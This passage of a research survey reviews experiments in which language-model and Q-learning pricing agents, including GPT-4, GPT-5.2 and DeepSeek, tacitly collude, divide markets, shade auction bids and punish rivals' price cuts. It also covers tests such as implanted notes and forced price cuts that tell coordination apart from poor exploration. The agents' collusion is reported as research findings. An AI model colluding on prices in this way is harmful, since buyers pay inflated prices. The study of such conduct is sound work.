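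Lin and colleagues say that these agents over-produced and seldom explored alternatives. A firm whose rival makes only 5 units does best by making 57.5, which would have raised its profit on that product from 1,400 to about 1,650. So a high concentration index can't establish collusion by itself and has to be read alongside the surplus ratio.

### Why stay out of the rival's product?

Once the firms have divided the products completely, each has a reason to break the arrangement. Firm 1 can see that product B, which it could make for 50, sells for 70. If it makes q units of B, the price falls to 70 − q/2 and it earns (20 − q/2) × q. It earns the most, 200, by making 20 units, which raises its profit for the round from 1,800 to 2,000. Firm 2's profit falls to 1,200, because it now sells its 60 units at 60 instead of 70. Firm 1 gains only 11 percent, but a firm thinking only about the current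 round would take it, so if a firm stays out, something else must explain why.

Tacit collusion is one. If firm 1 enters product B, firm 2 can enter product A in return, and at competitive outputs each of them earns 1,444 instead of 1,800. With a permanent return to competition as the threat, staying out pays for any firm whose patience is at least

200 / (2,000 − 1,444) ≈ 0.36

This is slightly below the threshold of 0.40 in the pricing market, so by the folk theorem two firms could sustain the division without communicating. The agents did not always treat the division as settled. The revised paper prints the notes of one agent that was considering returning to the product it had left.

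The firms' different production costs are a simpler explanation for the division. Under competition, firm 1 makes 26.7 units of product B a round at a cost of 50 each, though firm 2 could make them for 40, which wastes about 267 a round. Dividing the market ends that waste, and the same is true for product A. For each product, buyers lose 444 a round compared with competition and the firms gain 356, a combined loss of only 89. An outside observer might therefore see each firm's focus on the product it makes most cheaply as good management.

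Two copies of one model could also arrive at this outcome without considering each other. An agent that follows the rule "make only the product with the lower cost" will pick A when A costs it 40 and B costs it 50, and B when the costs are reversed. The prompt in the revised paper makes this rule more likely because it suggests that a firm might make little or none of a product that is expensive for it.

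Making only the cheaper product would be a crude rule, though. A firm with these costs and no rival would make 55 units of the cheaper product and 45 of the more expensive one, since selling more of one product keeps lowering its price. The cost gap of 10 justifies some specialisation but not complete withdrawal. An agent that makes none of the more expensive product is either using a rough rule of thumb or deliberately leaving that product to its rival. Its output is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an experimenter would have to make one agent start making the other's product and check whether the other retaliates.

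### When costs are equal

Lin and colleagues also tested pairs of firms with no cost advantage over each other. Both products cost each firm 40 to make in some pairs and 50 in others. These firms split each product roughly evenly instead of dividing the market, though they specialised slightly more than competition predicts.

In the equal-cost runs, the agents could have gained by dividing the market. At a cost of 50, two firms that each took one product would earn 1,250 a round, against 1,111 under competition. But when costs are equal, nothing indicates which firm should take which product, and the agents couldn't send messages to settle it. Unequal costs could therefore give firms a reason to specialise, help two colluding firms pick different products, or both. The equal-cost runs are evidence against the idea that these agents look for a way to divide any market they are put in, but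 they don't show which of the two roles the cost gap played in the other runs.

Lin and colleagues say that equal-cost pairs did occasionally restrict output. In one run with all costs at 50, total output of each product moved away from the competitive level of 66.7 units towards the monopoly level of 50, where the price would be 75 instead of 66.7. Neither firm left a product to the other, so this looks more like the high prices of the previous section than like market division.

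The revised paper also includes a run with costs of 49 and 50, which is the most useful case for telling the explanations apart. At those costs, competition would give the firms 34.7 and 32.7 units of each product, a nearly even split, and specialising would save only about 33 a round per product. Lin and colleagues say that the agents divide the market distinctly even when costs differ only slightly. Such a small saving can hardly explain this, but the rule of thumb still could, because it depends only on which cost is lower.

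Market division has also appeared with newer models and between different models. In *Institutional AI*, a study mainly of rules and penalties, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found severe division in half of the 90 runs without rules, and pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model. This makes it less likely that the result depends on two copies of one model reasoning alike. The cost explanation remains possible, because two different models can both notice which product is cheaper to make.

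### When the firms set prices and invest

In the first version of their paper, Lin and colleagues also tried a market in which the agents priced two products and could invest to lower their unit costs. Each firm started with $8,500 and unit costs of $100, and neither had an advantage in either product. A firm could spend $10,000 to cut one product's unit cost to $80, and another $10,000 to cut it to $50.

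The prompt came close to recommending specialisation. It told the agents that they didn't need to sell both products and that a firm losing on one should consider focusing on the other. Lin and colleagues added the first statement because agents kept assuming they had to sell both.

Even so, only two of the ten runs ended with each firm monopolising a different product. In seven, one firm earned so much more than its rival that it could afford to invest in both products, and it took over both. In the last run, the two firms matched each other's investments and charged the same price, above the competitive level. Buyers can do badly in all three cases, but a firm that drives its rival out of both products isn't colluding with it. Much of the neat division in the main experiment may have arisen because costs were fixed and mirrored between the firms, and because the firms chose quantities.

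### Restricting output in a single market

With only one product, agents have no separate markets to divide, so any restraint has to show up in total output. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) tested this with agents that chose both their output and how much to invest in lowering their unit cost. The agents saw their own past decisions, total output, prices and profits, but not the formulas behind them.

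When language-model firms faced each other, they produced less than the competitive amount and their prices stayed above the competitive level. The paper is inconsistent about how far above. According to the introduction, prices sometimes reach 200 percent of the competitive price, which is double, but according to the abstract they are up to 200 percent above it, which would be triple.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents weren't simply bad at the task. GPT-4 made good decisions against an opponent that always played the competitive strategy and against one that always chose its best reply to the previous round, and prices in those markets were competitive. The agents' investment decisions, which mostly affect their own costs, were also closer to optimal than their output decisions, which affect everyone's price. If the agents were generally poor optimisers, one would expect both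 decisions to be equally far off.

This is better evidence of mutual restraint than the market-division runs, because no cost advantage can explain it. It still isn't conclusive, because a fixed or mechanical opponent is easier to learn about than another language model that is also experimenting. In markets with several firms, medium and large firms held back, but small ones often produced at least as much as they would under competition. In a cartel, that pattern would let the small firms benefit from the higher price without cutting their own output.

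### Holding back bids

Buyers, like sellers, can collude. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If two bidders both value an item at v, each gains by slightly outbidding the other until both bid v and neither makes a profit. If they both bid almost nothing, each wins half the time and earns about half of v per auction on average, while the auctioneer gets almost nothing. The economists Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found that Q-learning programs can end up bidding low in such auctions.

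In March 2024, Fish and colleagues ran the same auction with GPT-4, for 300 rounds at a time. The item was worth $1, $3.20 or $10. After each round, a losing bidder learned the winning bid, and a winner learned the lowest bid that would have won, which was in effect the rival's bid. Google gives bidders similar feedback in its advertising auctions.

Both instructions set the highest long-run profit as the goal and encouraged the agent to explore, but each included a different true reminder. The reminder in A1 was that lower bids lead to lower payments and so to higher profits when the agent wins, and the one in A2 was that higher bids make winning more likely.

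Each instruction had 12 runs. The A2 agents bid close to the item's full value and earned 0.6 percent of it on average. The A1 agents often bid well below the value and earned 11.5 percent of it each. Together the two A1 bidders kept 23 percent of the value, and the auctioneer received the rest. Perfect collusion would have let the bidders keep all of it.

If both A1 agents had bid 0.77 of the value every time, each would have won half the auctions and earned 0.115 on average. Either one could have bid 0.78, won every auction and earned 0.22. The low bids are striking because this would have nearly doubled the agent's profit, a far larger gain than the 11 percent from re-entering a rival's product. The experiment doesn't show whether fear of a bidding war kept the bids low.

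The first two rounds of one A1 run show how bids can come down without any plan to cooperate. The item was worth $1. The agent bid 0.90 and won, then learned that 0.30 would have been enough. It noted that competition seemed low and bid 0.40 in the next round, but the rival had raised its bid to 0.50 and won. The agent then learned that 0.51 would have beaten the rival.

As in the pricing experiment, agents competed harder when reminded about volume. Fish and colleagues later repeated their pricing runs with GPT-5.2 but not the auctions, so their bidding result covers only a 2023 model.

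Tolety's *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* (November 2025) tested several language models in repeated Dutch auctions, again without communication. In a Dutch auction, the price moves step by step until somebody accepts it. Here, a platform posted payouts to the bidders, and each agent decided when to accept. The bidders do better as a group if nobody accepts too early. In small auctions, the agents obtained payouts above the competitive level, but payouts returned to that level as Tolety added bidders.

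Theory predicts this pattern. In the simplest version of such a game, the patience needed to hold out follows the same formula as for firms selling identical goods, rising from 0.5 with two bidders to 0.9 with ten. Tolety derives a threshold for his auction and finds that the simulations match it.

Some models converged on an obvious moment to accept, which economists call a focal point, while others timed their acceptance according to the theoretical incentives. A focal point can partly substitute for an agreement, because bidders who can't talk can all expect the others to choose the same moment. Similarly, the firms in the Cournot market may have used their unequal costs to work out which product to make.

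## Are the high prices coordination or a failure to find the best price?

If two agents that don't communicate both charge 1.80, either one could earn about 11 percent more in the next period by dropping to 1.61. An agent may pass up that gain because it expects its rival to respond with a price war, or because it has never tried 1.61 and doesn't know what it would earn there. Buyers pay 1.80 in both cases, but a more capable model should stop missing the gain out of ignorance, and it may get better at keeping prices high through the threat of a price war.

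### What coordination would look like

Harrington's definition of collusion requires rewards and punishments. In an experiment, agents meet this definition if three things are true: an agent responds to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price enough to make the cut unprofitable, the rival expects this response, and the rival would lower its price if it did not expect it.

High prices can also arise without any of this, because an agent may explore too little. If it rarely tries prices well below its current one, it can't learn that one of them would earn more, and it may draw the wrong conclusion from its own record. In the sample run shown earlier, the agent earned 21.19 at a price of 2.00 in period 2 and 31.25 at 1.95 in period 7. Most of that difference came from the rival's price, which had risen from 1.75 to 1.90.

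The agents may also be anchoring on an opening price. Language models tend to favor round numbers and numbers that appear in their prompts, so an agent might start from a familiar markup and adjust in small steps around it.

Caution about low prices is the failure that looks most like coordination. Business writing contains many warnings about price wars, and a model trained on it could avoid low prices as a general rule, without working out how its rival would respond. Its notes might then look the same as those of a firm that fears retaliation.

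Some learning rules also push prices up on their own, because they credit a high price with profits it earned only while the rival's price was also high.

A forced price cut can distinguish these cases from coordination, because only an agent that punishes price cuts has a reason to respond more strongly than its own immediate profit would justify.

### Planting a thought about price wars

Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans for signs that an agent expected retaliation. The plans from the 42 main runs contained 88,419 sentences, and only 239 of them mention a price war. A program that compares sentences by meaning placed 221 of the 239 closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60 percent of those came from agents with P1, the instruction that led to higher prices.

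To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers used a method they call implantation. They returned finished runs to an earlier period, changed an agent's notes and asked it for a price again. They chose three sentences from the agents' own plans, all advising against steep or constant price cuts because of the risk of a price war. In each case, they replaced the agent's plans with one of these sentences, emptied its insights file and compared the new price with the agent's original price. They did this with each sentence for both agents in 42 runs, at every period from 2 to 13, for a total of 3,024 cases.

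The planted sentence raised the price by 0.039 on average (p < 0.0001). That is about 4 percent of the monopoly markup (the monopoly price minus cost, or 0.925), though Fish and colleagues report about 5 percent. It is also about a twelfth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

Blanking the insights file could account for some of the rise. A second experiment used the same periods and also blanked the file, but planted one of four sentences about undercutting the rival. Over 4,032 cases, the price fell by 0.038. Since both experiments blanked the file, the loss of the insights can't explain why the price rose in one and fell in the other.

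| Planted sentence | P1 runs | P2 runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the rival | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |

The warning had less effect on P1 agents, and Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that P1 already disposes an agent to avoid price wars, even when its plans don't mention them. The weaker effect could also be because P1 agents were already charging more, which left them less room to raise prices and more room to lower them. The difference in effect between the two planted sentences is similar under both instructions, 0.070 for P1 and 0.083 for P2.

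The implantation test shows that the agents act on their notes and that a warning about price wars can keep a price up. It is weaker evidence that such warnings caused the high prices in the original runs. In those runs, one sentence out of 370 mentioned price wars, while in the test the planted sentence was the whole plan. The test also covers periods 2 to 13, long before the final 50 periods in which the team measured the high prices. Finally, the planted sentence is closer to an instruction than to a forecast. An agent with a note to avoid drastic price drops will probably avoid them whether or not its rival would retaliate.

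Another result raises the same doubt. When the researchers changed P2 to say that earlier profit is better than later profit, the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, but their average price was 1.685, against 1.689 without the change.

### How strong is the punishment?

Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment in the prices themselves. They fitted a regression in which an agent's price depends on its own last price and its rival's last price:

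price now = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price

The constant can differ for each firm in each run, and the data come from periods 101 to 300. A positive b means an agent tends to price lower after its rival priced low and higher after its rival priced high, as it would under a reward-punishment strategy. A positive a means prices are sticky, so any punishment fades over several periods instead of ending at once.

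Both coefficients were positive under both instructions and larger under P1. Fish and colleagues conclude that the agents' behavior is consistent with a reward-punishment strategy, and that the strategy is steeper under the instruction that led to higher prices. The size of the punishments can also be calculated from the coefficients.

| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own last price (a) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
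| Weight on rival's last price (b) | 0.103 | 0.022 |
| Agent's price drop one period after a rival's cut of 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Agent's price drop if the rival's cut lasts | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Drop needed to make a lasting cut of 0.10 unprofitable | 0.087 | 0.033 |

Stickiness makes the response to a lasting cut larger, because each period's drop carries over into the next. Under P1, the response builds up to 0.10 × 0.103 / (1 − 0.484) ≈ 0.020.

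The last row comes from the demand formula, assuming that both firms start at the monopoly price of 1.925 under P1 and at the average price of 1.69 under P2. Under P1, a firm that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.825 raises its profit per potential buyer from 0.337 to 0.381, and it still earns 0.371 after its rival responds by drifting down to 1.905. The firm is better off in every period, so the cut is profitable however much it values future profits. To wipe out the gain, the rival would have to go down to about 1.838, a response more than four times as large.

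A one-period price cut is also profitable. The firm gains 0.043 immediately, and the rival's fading response costs it about 0.010 in total over all later periods, even with no discounting.

These responses are weaker than those of a firm that simply picks its most profitable price for the current period. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses such a firm as its comparison, and finds that it would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cuts. The P1 coefficient is 0.103 with a standard error of 0.046, so even the top of its 95 percent range, about 0.19, is below 0.29. The difference between P1 and P2 is 0.081, with a standard error of roughly 0.048 if the two estimates are independent, which isn't significant at the 5 percent level.

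A positive b is therefore poor evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu ran the same kind of regression on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, after telling it to care only about the current period. The coefficient was 0.21, twice GPT-4's, even though the agent had no reason to punish its rival. For the same reason, it means little that the two sellers' prices ended up close together in Garra's DeepSeek runs.

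The regression could still miss an agent that ignores small price changes but retaliates strongly against large ones. Because the regression averages over 200 mostly uneventful periods, such an agent would produce a small coefficient. Detecting one requires forcing a large price cut.

### Forcing a price cut

Tran and Yu copied a running market of language-model sellers, including the sellers' notes. In the copy, they forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, then compared the other seller's next price in the two versions. Both versions used the same random draws, so the cut was, as far as possible, the only difference between them.

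Of the models that priced from a prompt alone, with no instruction to punish, only GPT-5.2 passed. Using the prompt and note files of Fish and colleagues, it responded to a 10 percent price cut by lowering its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, compared with 0.37 for a firm that considers only current profit. It stopped responding this way when Tran and Yu told it that only the current period counted. This is how a reward-punishment strategy should behave, and matching the full cut is enough to deter it. In the two-firm market, a firm that cuts its price by 10 percent from the monopoly level for one period gains 0.068. It then loses 0.100 in the next period if it has returned to its old price and its rival matches the full cut.

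But punishing rivals didn't reliably lead to high profits. Only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. One settled above the monopoly price, two settled at low prices, in one the two sellers' prices were far apart, and in two prices were still falling when the runs ended at period 100. Average profit was 14 percent above the competitive level, but with only eight sessions the difference is not significant. The measured gains from cutting prices were also too noisy to show whether a cut lost money. gpt-oss-20b did not punish rivals even at the same high reasoning effort, so effort alone doesn't explain GPT-5.2's behavior.

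Sellers that punish price cuts and sellers that ignore them can charge the same high prices. Tran and Yu trained a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against scripted rivals and then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Agents trained against a rival that always copied their last price learned to keep prices high, as did most of those trained against a rival that kept undercutting. In the main example of each kind, both sellers charged twice their cost and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price by 10 percent. In the pair trained against the copying rival, the other seller ignored the cut, and the cut raised the first seller's profit. In the pair trained against the undercutting rival, the other seller matched the cut in full, and the cut lost money. This punishment was fragile, though,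 and appeared in only four of nine training runs.

Mentioning price wars did not reliably indicate that a model would retaliate either. Price wars or retaliation appeared in 46 percent of GPT-5.2's responses and in up to 16 percent of the open models' responses, but of these models only GPT-5.2 retaliated. Lee and Park found across nine models that a model's description of its pricing can differ from how it prices.

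### Prices above the monopoly price

Some of GPT-4's P1 runs ended above the monopoly price, which is the hardest result to explain as coordination. If both firms charge 2.10, each earns 0.315, less than the 0.337 they would each earn at 1.925. In repeated-game theory, the threat of punishment can keep prices that high, but two firms planning to collude would have no reason to choose such a price or to punish a move away from it. A firm that cut its price alone could earn even more, 0.466 at a price of about 1.72, if its rival stayed at 2.10.

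GPT-4 found the best price in every single-seller run, so it isn't simply bad at pricing. It overshot when it had a rival. One likely reason is that the loss from overshooting is small and hard to notice. Two sellers who drift up together from 1.925 to 2.10 lose only 7 percent of their profit, and each one's sales also change whenever the other changes its price.

The high prices could also come from the agents' attachment to particular numbers. One test is to change the currency so that every cost and price is ten times larger. Firms that are competing or colluding should scale their prices to match, but an agent following a rule of thumb may not. Tran and Yu ran this test on six open models, one of them both with and without extra reasoning, and the change shifted the results in six of the seven cases.

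On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 1.86 in the original currency and 0.98 in the larger one. Someone who ran only the second experiment would have reported an almost perfect cartel, but in the first the model priced far above the monopoly level. In both experiments, it responded to a rival's price cut no more than a firm looking only at current profit would.

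These are mostly small models, so the finding may not hold for GPT-4 or newer frontier models. But it shows that an average price can be close to the monopoly level just because of the units used.

### The argument over Q-learning

Economists had already debated this question about Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Calvano and colleagues used. *Learning to Charge More*, a 2025 paper on how Q-learning firms lock in high prices, gives the usual terms. Collusion is "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and "spurious" if the programs fail to find a profitable undercut. Calvano and colleagues concluded that their programs' collusion was genuine because the programs responded to a forced price cut and the cut was unprofitable.

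Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attributed the high prices to imperfect exploration rather than coordination. A program that stops experimenting too early may settle on a high price because it never properly tested lower ones. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, cites simulations in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes traced the high prices to the standard learning rule, which revises one estimate per period. They also tested programs that set prices to maximize only current profit. When these programs revised every estimate each period, using the profit each price would have earned, prices fell to the competitive level.

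Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, worked out why the standard rule goes wrong. Suppose each of two programs can charge only 1.47 or 1.92, and each keeps one running estimate of profit per price. They have no memory of past prices, so they can't punish anyone. The profits in the two-firm market are:

| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.92 |
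|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.368 |
| Charge 1.92 | 0.118 | 0.337 |

The lower price earns more whatever the rival does, so two programs that each maximize their own profit should both end up charging it. Now suppose both are charging 1.92 and one of them tries 1.47. Its profit rises from 0.337 to 0.368, so it switches. The rival's profit drops to 0.118, and it soon switches too. Both now earn 0.223, and their estimates for 1.47 fall towards that figure. But the first program has barely updated its estimate for 1.92 since both were charging that price, so the estimate is still near 0.337, and the high price starts to look better again. If both programs go back to 1.92 at about the same time, each earns 0.337 and the cycle restarts.

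Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The two programs experiment independently, but their errors are linked because each program's profit depends on both programs' actions. The effect disappears if the programs explore carefully or update all their estimates at the same speed.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, looked at the inner workings of Q-learning and saw no immediate reason for alarm. In the later journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, they argue that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only over timescales that don't matter to a firm. They add that the competitors in these simulations use the same algorithm, start at the same moment and have identical settings and price lists, even though the first alternative pricing rule does better. Firms that synchronised to that degree would probably have needed an explicit agreement in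 the first place.

The same three researchers also showed that programs can produce the response Calvano and colleagues found, in which the rival cuts its price and prices then recover, without being in equilibrium or punishing a deviation. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to check every possible deviation.

In 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of pricing agents, froze them and calculated the best possible plan against each frozen partner. The one-period price cut that Calvano and colleagues had tested was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But the best plan, which could keep deviating and take the partner's reactions into account, raised profit by 17.5 percent on average. In five pairs that they trained for longer, to the original stopping rule, the gain was still 10.4 percent.

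Other checks also gave evidence against the idea that the programs were punishing price cuts. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its partner cut its own price to about 1.51 in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after a price cut. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had found the same response earlier. A strategy can in principle punish any departure from a set price, but human cartels are not known to punish members for charging more. When the trained programs faced a scripted seller that would cooperate until it was undercut, 77 percent of them undercut it within four periods and set off a permanent price war.

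Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the profitable deviations. But collusion almost vanished when Calvano and colleagues' programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profits, which is hard to explain as just a failure to explore. In the Q-learning case, the punishment seems to deter simple undercutting but leave cleverer undercutting profitable.

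Some of these objections don't apply to language models. The agents need no training period, which removes the objection about timescales. Two shops can run the same model with similar instructions without any agreement, just as they can use the same spreadsheet. Language-model agents also don't train against one particular partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso swapped partners among Q-learning pairs, the agents lost 80 percent of their price premium, whereas the P1 and P2 agents from the earlier experiment kept prices high against each other.

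Poor exploration might still explain the high prices of GPT-4 agents. Unlike some Q-learning programs, these agents start with the basic fact that a lower price sells more. But they may not have a good estimate of how much more, and 300 periods against a rival that keeps changing its price is a poor way to get one. Something like spontaneous coupling may also occur in language-model agents. Their weights don't change during a run, but they are given a history in which high prices earned well because both sellers were charging them.

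The most useful thing to take from earlier work is its list of tests. An experimenter who forces an agent to cut its price should also force a rise, and should search for the most profitable deviation. That search is harder with a language model, which has no table of 225 situations to read through, so the experimenter has to sample deviations in copies of the market.

### High prices without threats

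*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can arise without either punishment or error. This result explains the earlier case of the learning seller and the random seller, and a small example shows how it works.

Two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make. Buyers will pay up to 1 and choose the cheaper seller, so the monopoly price is 1 and competition should push the price to about zero. Seller B ignores its rival and draws its price at random from a fixed distribution. It charges 1 with probability 0.37 and otherwise charges between 0.37 and 1. For any x in that range, the probability that its price is at least x is 0.37/x.

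Seller A learns from experience which price earns the most against B. If A charges x, for any x between 0.37 and 1, it makes the sale whenever B is more expensive. This happens with probability 0.37/x, so A earns about 0.37 whatever it charges. B can adjust these probabilities very slightly to make a price just under 1 the best choice for A. A then sells in the 37 percent of periods when B charges 1. B sells in the rest at an average price of 0.58, so it also earns 0.37. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, when competition should have pushed the price close to zero.

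Neither seller has a reason to change its method. A is already charging its best price given B's odds. B could take every sale for a while by always charging 0.95, but A would learn to go below that, and the price would start to fall. A's ordinary learning affects B much as a punishment would, although A is only pursuing its own profit.

The general result doesn't depend on these exact odds. It holds for any first seller whose learning method guarantees that no single fixed price would have earned it more in hindsight, as long as the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. Both then earn a fixed share of the monopoly revenue. The shares in the proofs are small, but numerical evidence from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggests that prices reach at least 74 percent of the monopoly level, the figure in the example. The result also extends to a version of logit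 demand. In the simpler market with identical goods, prices converge to the competitive level if both sellers use common learning methods of this type, and the high prices arise when only one of them does.

In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Jason Hartline (2026) objects that collusion takes two sellers, and that only the random seller is behaving non-competitively, because the learner does exactly what a good pricing program should do when demand is stable. He argues that any reasonable definition of collusion must leave each seller some sensible way of not colluding, and that the learner is already behaving that way.

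That argument settles what to call the outcome, but Hartline accepts that the prices are a problem. The example matters for language-model agents because unresponsive sellers are easy to find among them. In Tran and Yu's tests, Qwen3-8B lowered its price by only 0.09 for each unit its rival cut. Such an agent would still have to choose its prices at random with suitable odds, because a competent rival would undercut a fixed high price, but many different odds work. Paired with a rival that prices well, the agent could keep prices up by accident, and Hartline warns that a regulator may struggle to distinguish it from a seller manipulating the market on purpose.

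## Under what conditions do silent sellers return to competitive prices?

Sellers can hold prices up by threatening each other only if they care about later profit and notice when a rival cuts its price. If a researcher removes either condition, prices should fall to the competitive level. If prices stay high, something other than a threat is holding them up. Researchers can therefore test for coordination by changing these conditions, as well as by forcing a price cut.

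In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tried both changes on pairs of language-model agents and then added more sellers. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) changed how often the agents set prices and how they saw the market's history. Prices fell in most of these experiments, though not always to the competitive level.

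### Patience and sight of the rival's prices

Keppo and colleagues begin with a simple model in which two sellers follow a grim trigger strategy, choosing each period between a high target price and the competitive price. The target price lasts only if both sellers are patient enough. A higher target requires more patience because undercutting it is more profitable.

In the model, a cheating seller can drop only to the competitive price, which is rarely the most profitable cut. In the two-firm market, dropping from 1.92 to 1.47 earns 0.368 for one period, while dropping to 1.66 earns 0.412. The restriction lowers the patience needed to sustain the monopoly price from 0.40 to about 0.21, but it doesn't change the direction of the model's predictions.

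In the second version of the model, a seller notices its rival's price cut only with probability ρ. The rival then sticks to the target price if its patience δ satisfies

δ ≥ gain from cheating / (gain from cheating + ρ × profit lost in each period of punishment)

In the two-firm market, the gain from cheating is 0.412 − 0.337 = 0.075 and the loss from punishment is 0.337 − 0.223 = 0.114. If the rival always notices a price cut, the patience threshold is 0.40, as before. It rises to 0.72 if the rival notices one cut in four and to 0.87 if it notices one in ten. If the rival never notices, no amount of patience is enough to prevent cheating. A seller is more tempted to cheat when its rival is less likely to notice, so if only one of the two can see prices, that one has the stronger reason to cheat.

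### The experiments with DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini

Keppo and colleagues used the logit market of the earlier studies and an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from the reasoning model R1. The prompt gave the agent its unit cost, a discount factor of either 0.95 or 0, its previous plan and up to 100 past periods, but not the demand formula. Each pairing had ten runs, and a run stopped when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 consecutive periods, or after 1,000 periods. Alone in the market, the model settled at 1.82, within 1 percent of the best price for a single seller.

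They repeated the pairings with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each pairing five times. The share of the gap in the table is how far the DeepSeek price is from the competitive price of 1.47 toward the monopoly price of 1.92.

| Pair of agents | DeepSeek price | Rise over competitive price | Share of the gap | GPT-5-mini price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 73% | 2.31 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 0% | 1.05 |
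| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 32% | 2.00 |
| Both patient, one blind to the rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 23% | 2.09 |

The first two rows fit the theory well. When the prompt set the discount factor to 0, the DeepSeek agents charged almost exactly the competitive price, so the patient pairs' 1.80 was due to the discount factor in their prompt, not to a general reluctance to charge low prices.

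The mixed pair is harder to explain, because the model rules out collusion with a seller who ignores the future, yet the price stayed 10 percent above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues interpret this as weakened collusion, but it may instead be price leadership, which requires no threat. If the patient seller knows that its rival will always charge whatever earns the most in the current period, the demand formula gives the patient seller a best steady price of about 1.64, to which the rival's best reply is about 1.55. The patient seller then earns 0.237 and the rival 0.295, both more than the 0.223 they would earn under competition. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient agent charged 1.65 on average and the short-sighted one 1.60. Price leadership alone would put the average price about 8 percent above the competitive level, which is most of the observed 10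 percent.

A similar account fits the pair with unequal data. In the run shown, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices settled at 1.60. The other agent tried raising its price, got no response, and began undercutting. It ended at 1.55, close to its best reply to 1.60, which is about 1.53. As the model predicts, the better-informed seller cheated. At those prices it earned 0.277 and its rival 0.248.

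Demand in this market has no random element, so the agent without price data could have deduced its rival's price cut from its own sales if it had worked out the demand curve. If both charge 1.60 and the rival drops to 1.55, the agent's share of buyers falls from 45 to 41 percent. The agent didn't try this, and noted that it was keeping its price unchanged out of caution. The deduction would be much harder in a real shop, where sales vary from day to day for many reasons.

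GPT-5-mini prices also fell when the two agents differed, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that their main findings carry over to a more capable model. But the GPT-5-mini prices started so high that the fall raised profits. If both sellers charge 2.31, each earns only 0.239, barely more than under competition, because so many buyers stay away. If both charge 2.00, each earns 0.333, almost the full monopoly profit. The collusion index is therefore about 0.14 for the patient pair and 0.96 for the mixed pair. Both buyers and sellers were better off with the mixed pair, whereas one would expect sellers' profits to fall when a cartel breaks up.

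The short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents made the opposite mistake. They charged 1.05, just above cost, and each earned about 0.023. Either one could have more than tripled its profit in the same period by raising its price to 1.33, as a seller that understood the market and cared only about the current period would have done. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated the discount factor of 0 as a reason to price as low as possible, perhaps because textbook competition between sellers of identical goods drives prices down to cost.

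### Why a different instruction about time changed nothing

At Harrington's suggestion, Fish and colleagues had already tried to lower prices by making GPT-4 agents put less weight on future profit. They changed the goal in P2, the instruction that led to lower prices, to maximising profit "over many periods" while recognising that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". Over 12 runs, the average price (1.685, against 1.689 under P2) and average profit (28.3, against 28.6) changed little.

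The researchers had reason to expect prices to fall. Theory links collusion to patience, and a 1993 experiment with human subjects found that discounting the future made sellers collude less. The researchers guess that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model think about it more. Psychologists describe a similar effect in people who try not to think of something and end up thinking of it more. The agents also wrote more about price wars in their plans, which fits the guess.

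A simpler explanation is that the theory predicts a fall in prices only when the discount factor drops below a threshold, and nothing in the new prompt implies such a drop. Sellers with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.5 both prefer sooner profit to later profit. Two firms need a discount factor of only about 0.17 to sustain a price of 1.70, roughly what these agents charged, so almost any reading of "sooner is preferred" leaves them above the threshold. A discount factor of 0 is below every threshold and turns the repeated game into a series of separate ones.

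So the two results don't conflict, even though one instruction about time removed the high prices and the other had no effect. The results could also differ because Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 rather than a DeepSeek model, and because their prompt still reminded the agents that they would sell more at lower prices.

It is less clear whether the DeepSeek agents used the discount factor to weigh profits. Keppo and colleagues report only pairs with discount factors of 0.95 and 0, both far from the threshold of 0.40. Agents that calculate would keep prices high at 0.5 but couldn't sustain the monopoly price at 0.3, while agents that merely react to the tone of the instruction would probably lower prices gradually as the discount factor fell. Runs at a few values between 0 and 0.95 would distinguish the two.

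### More sellers

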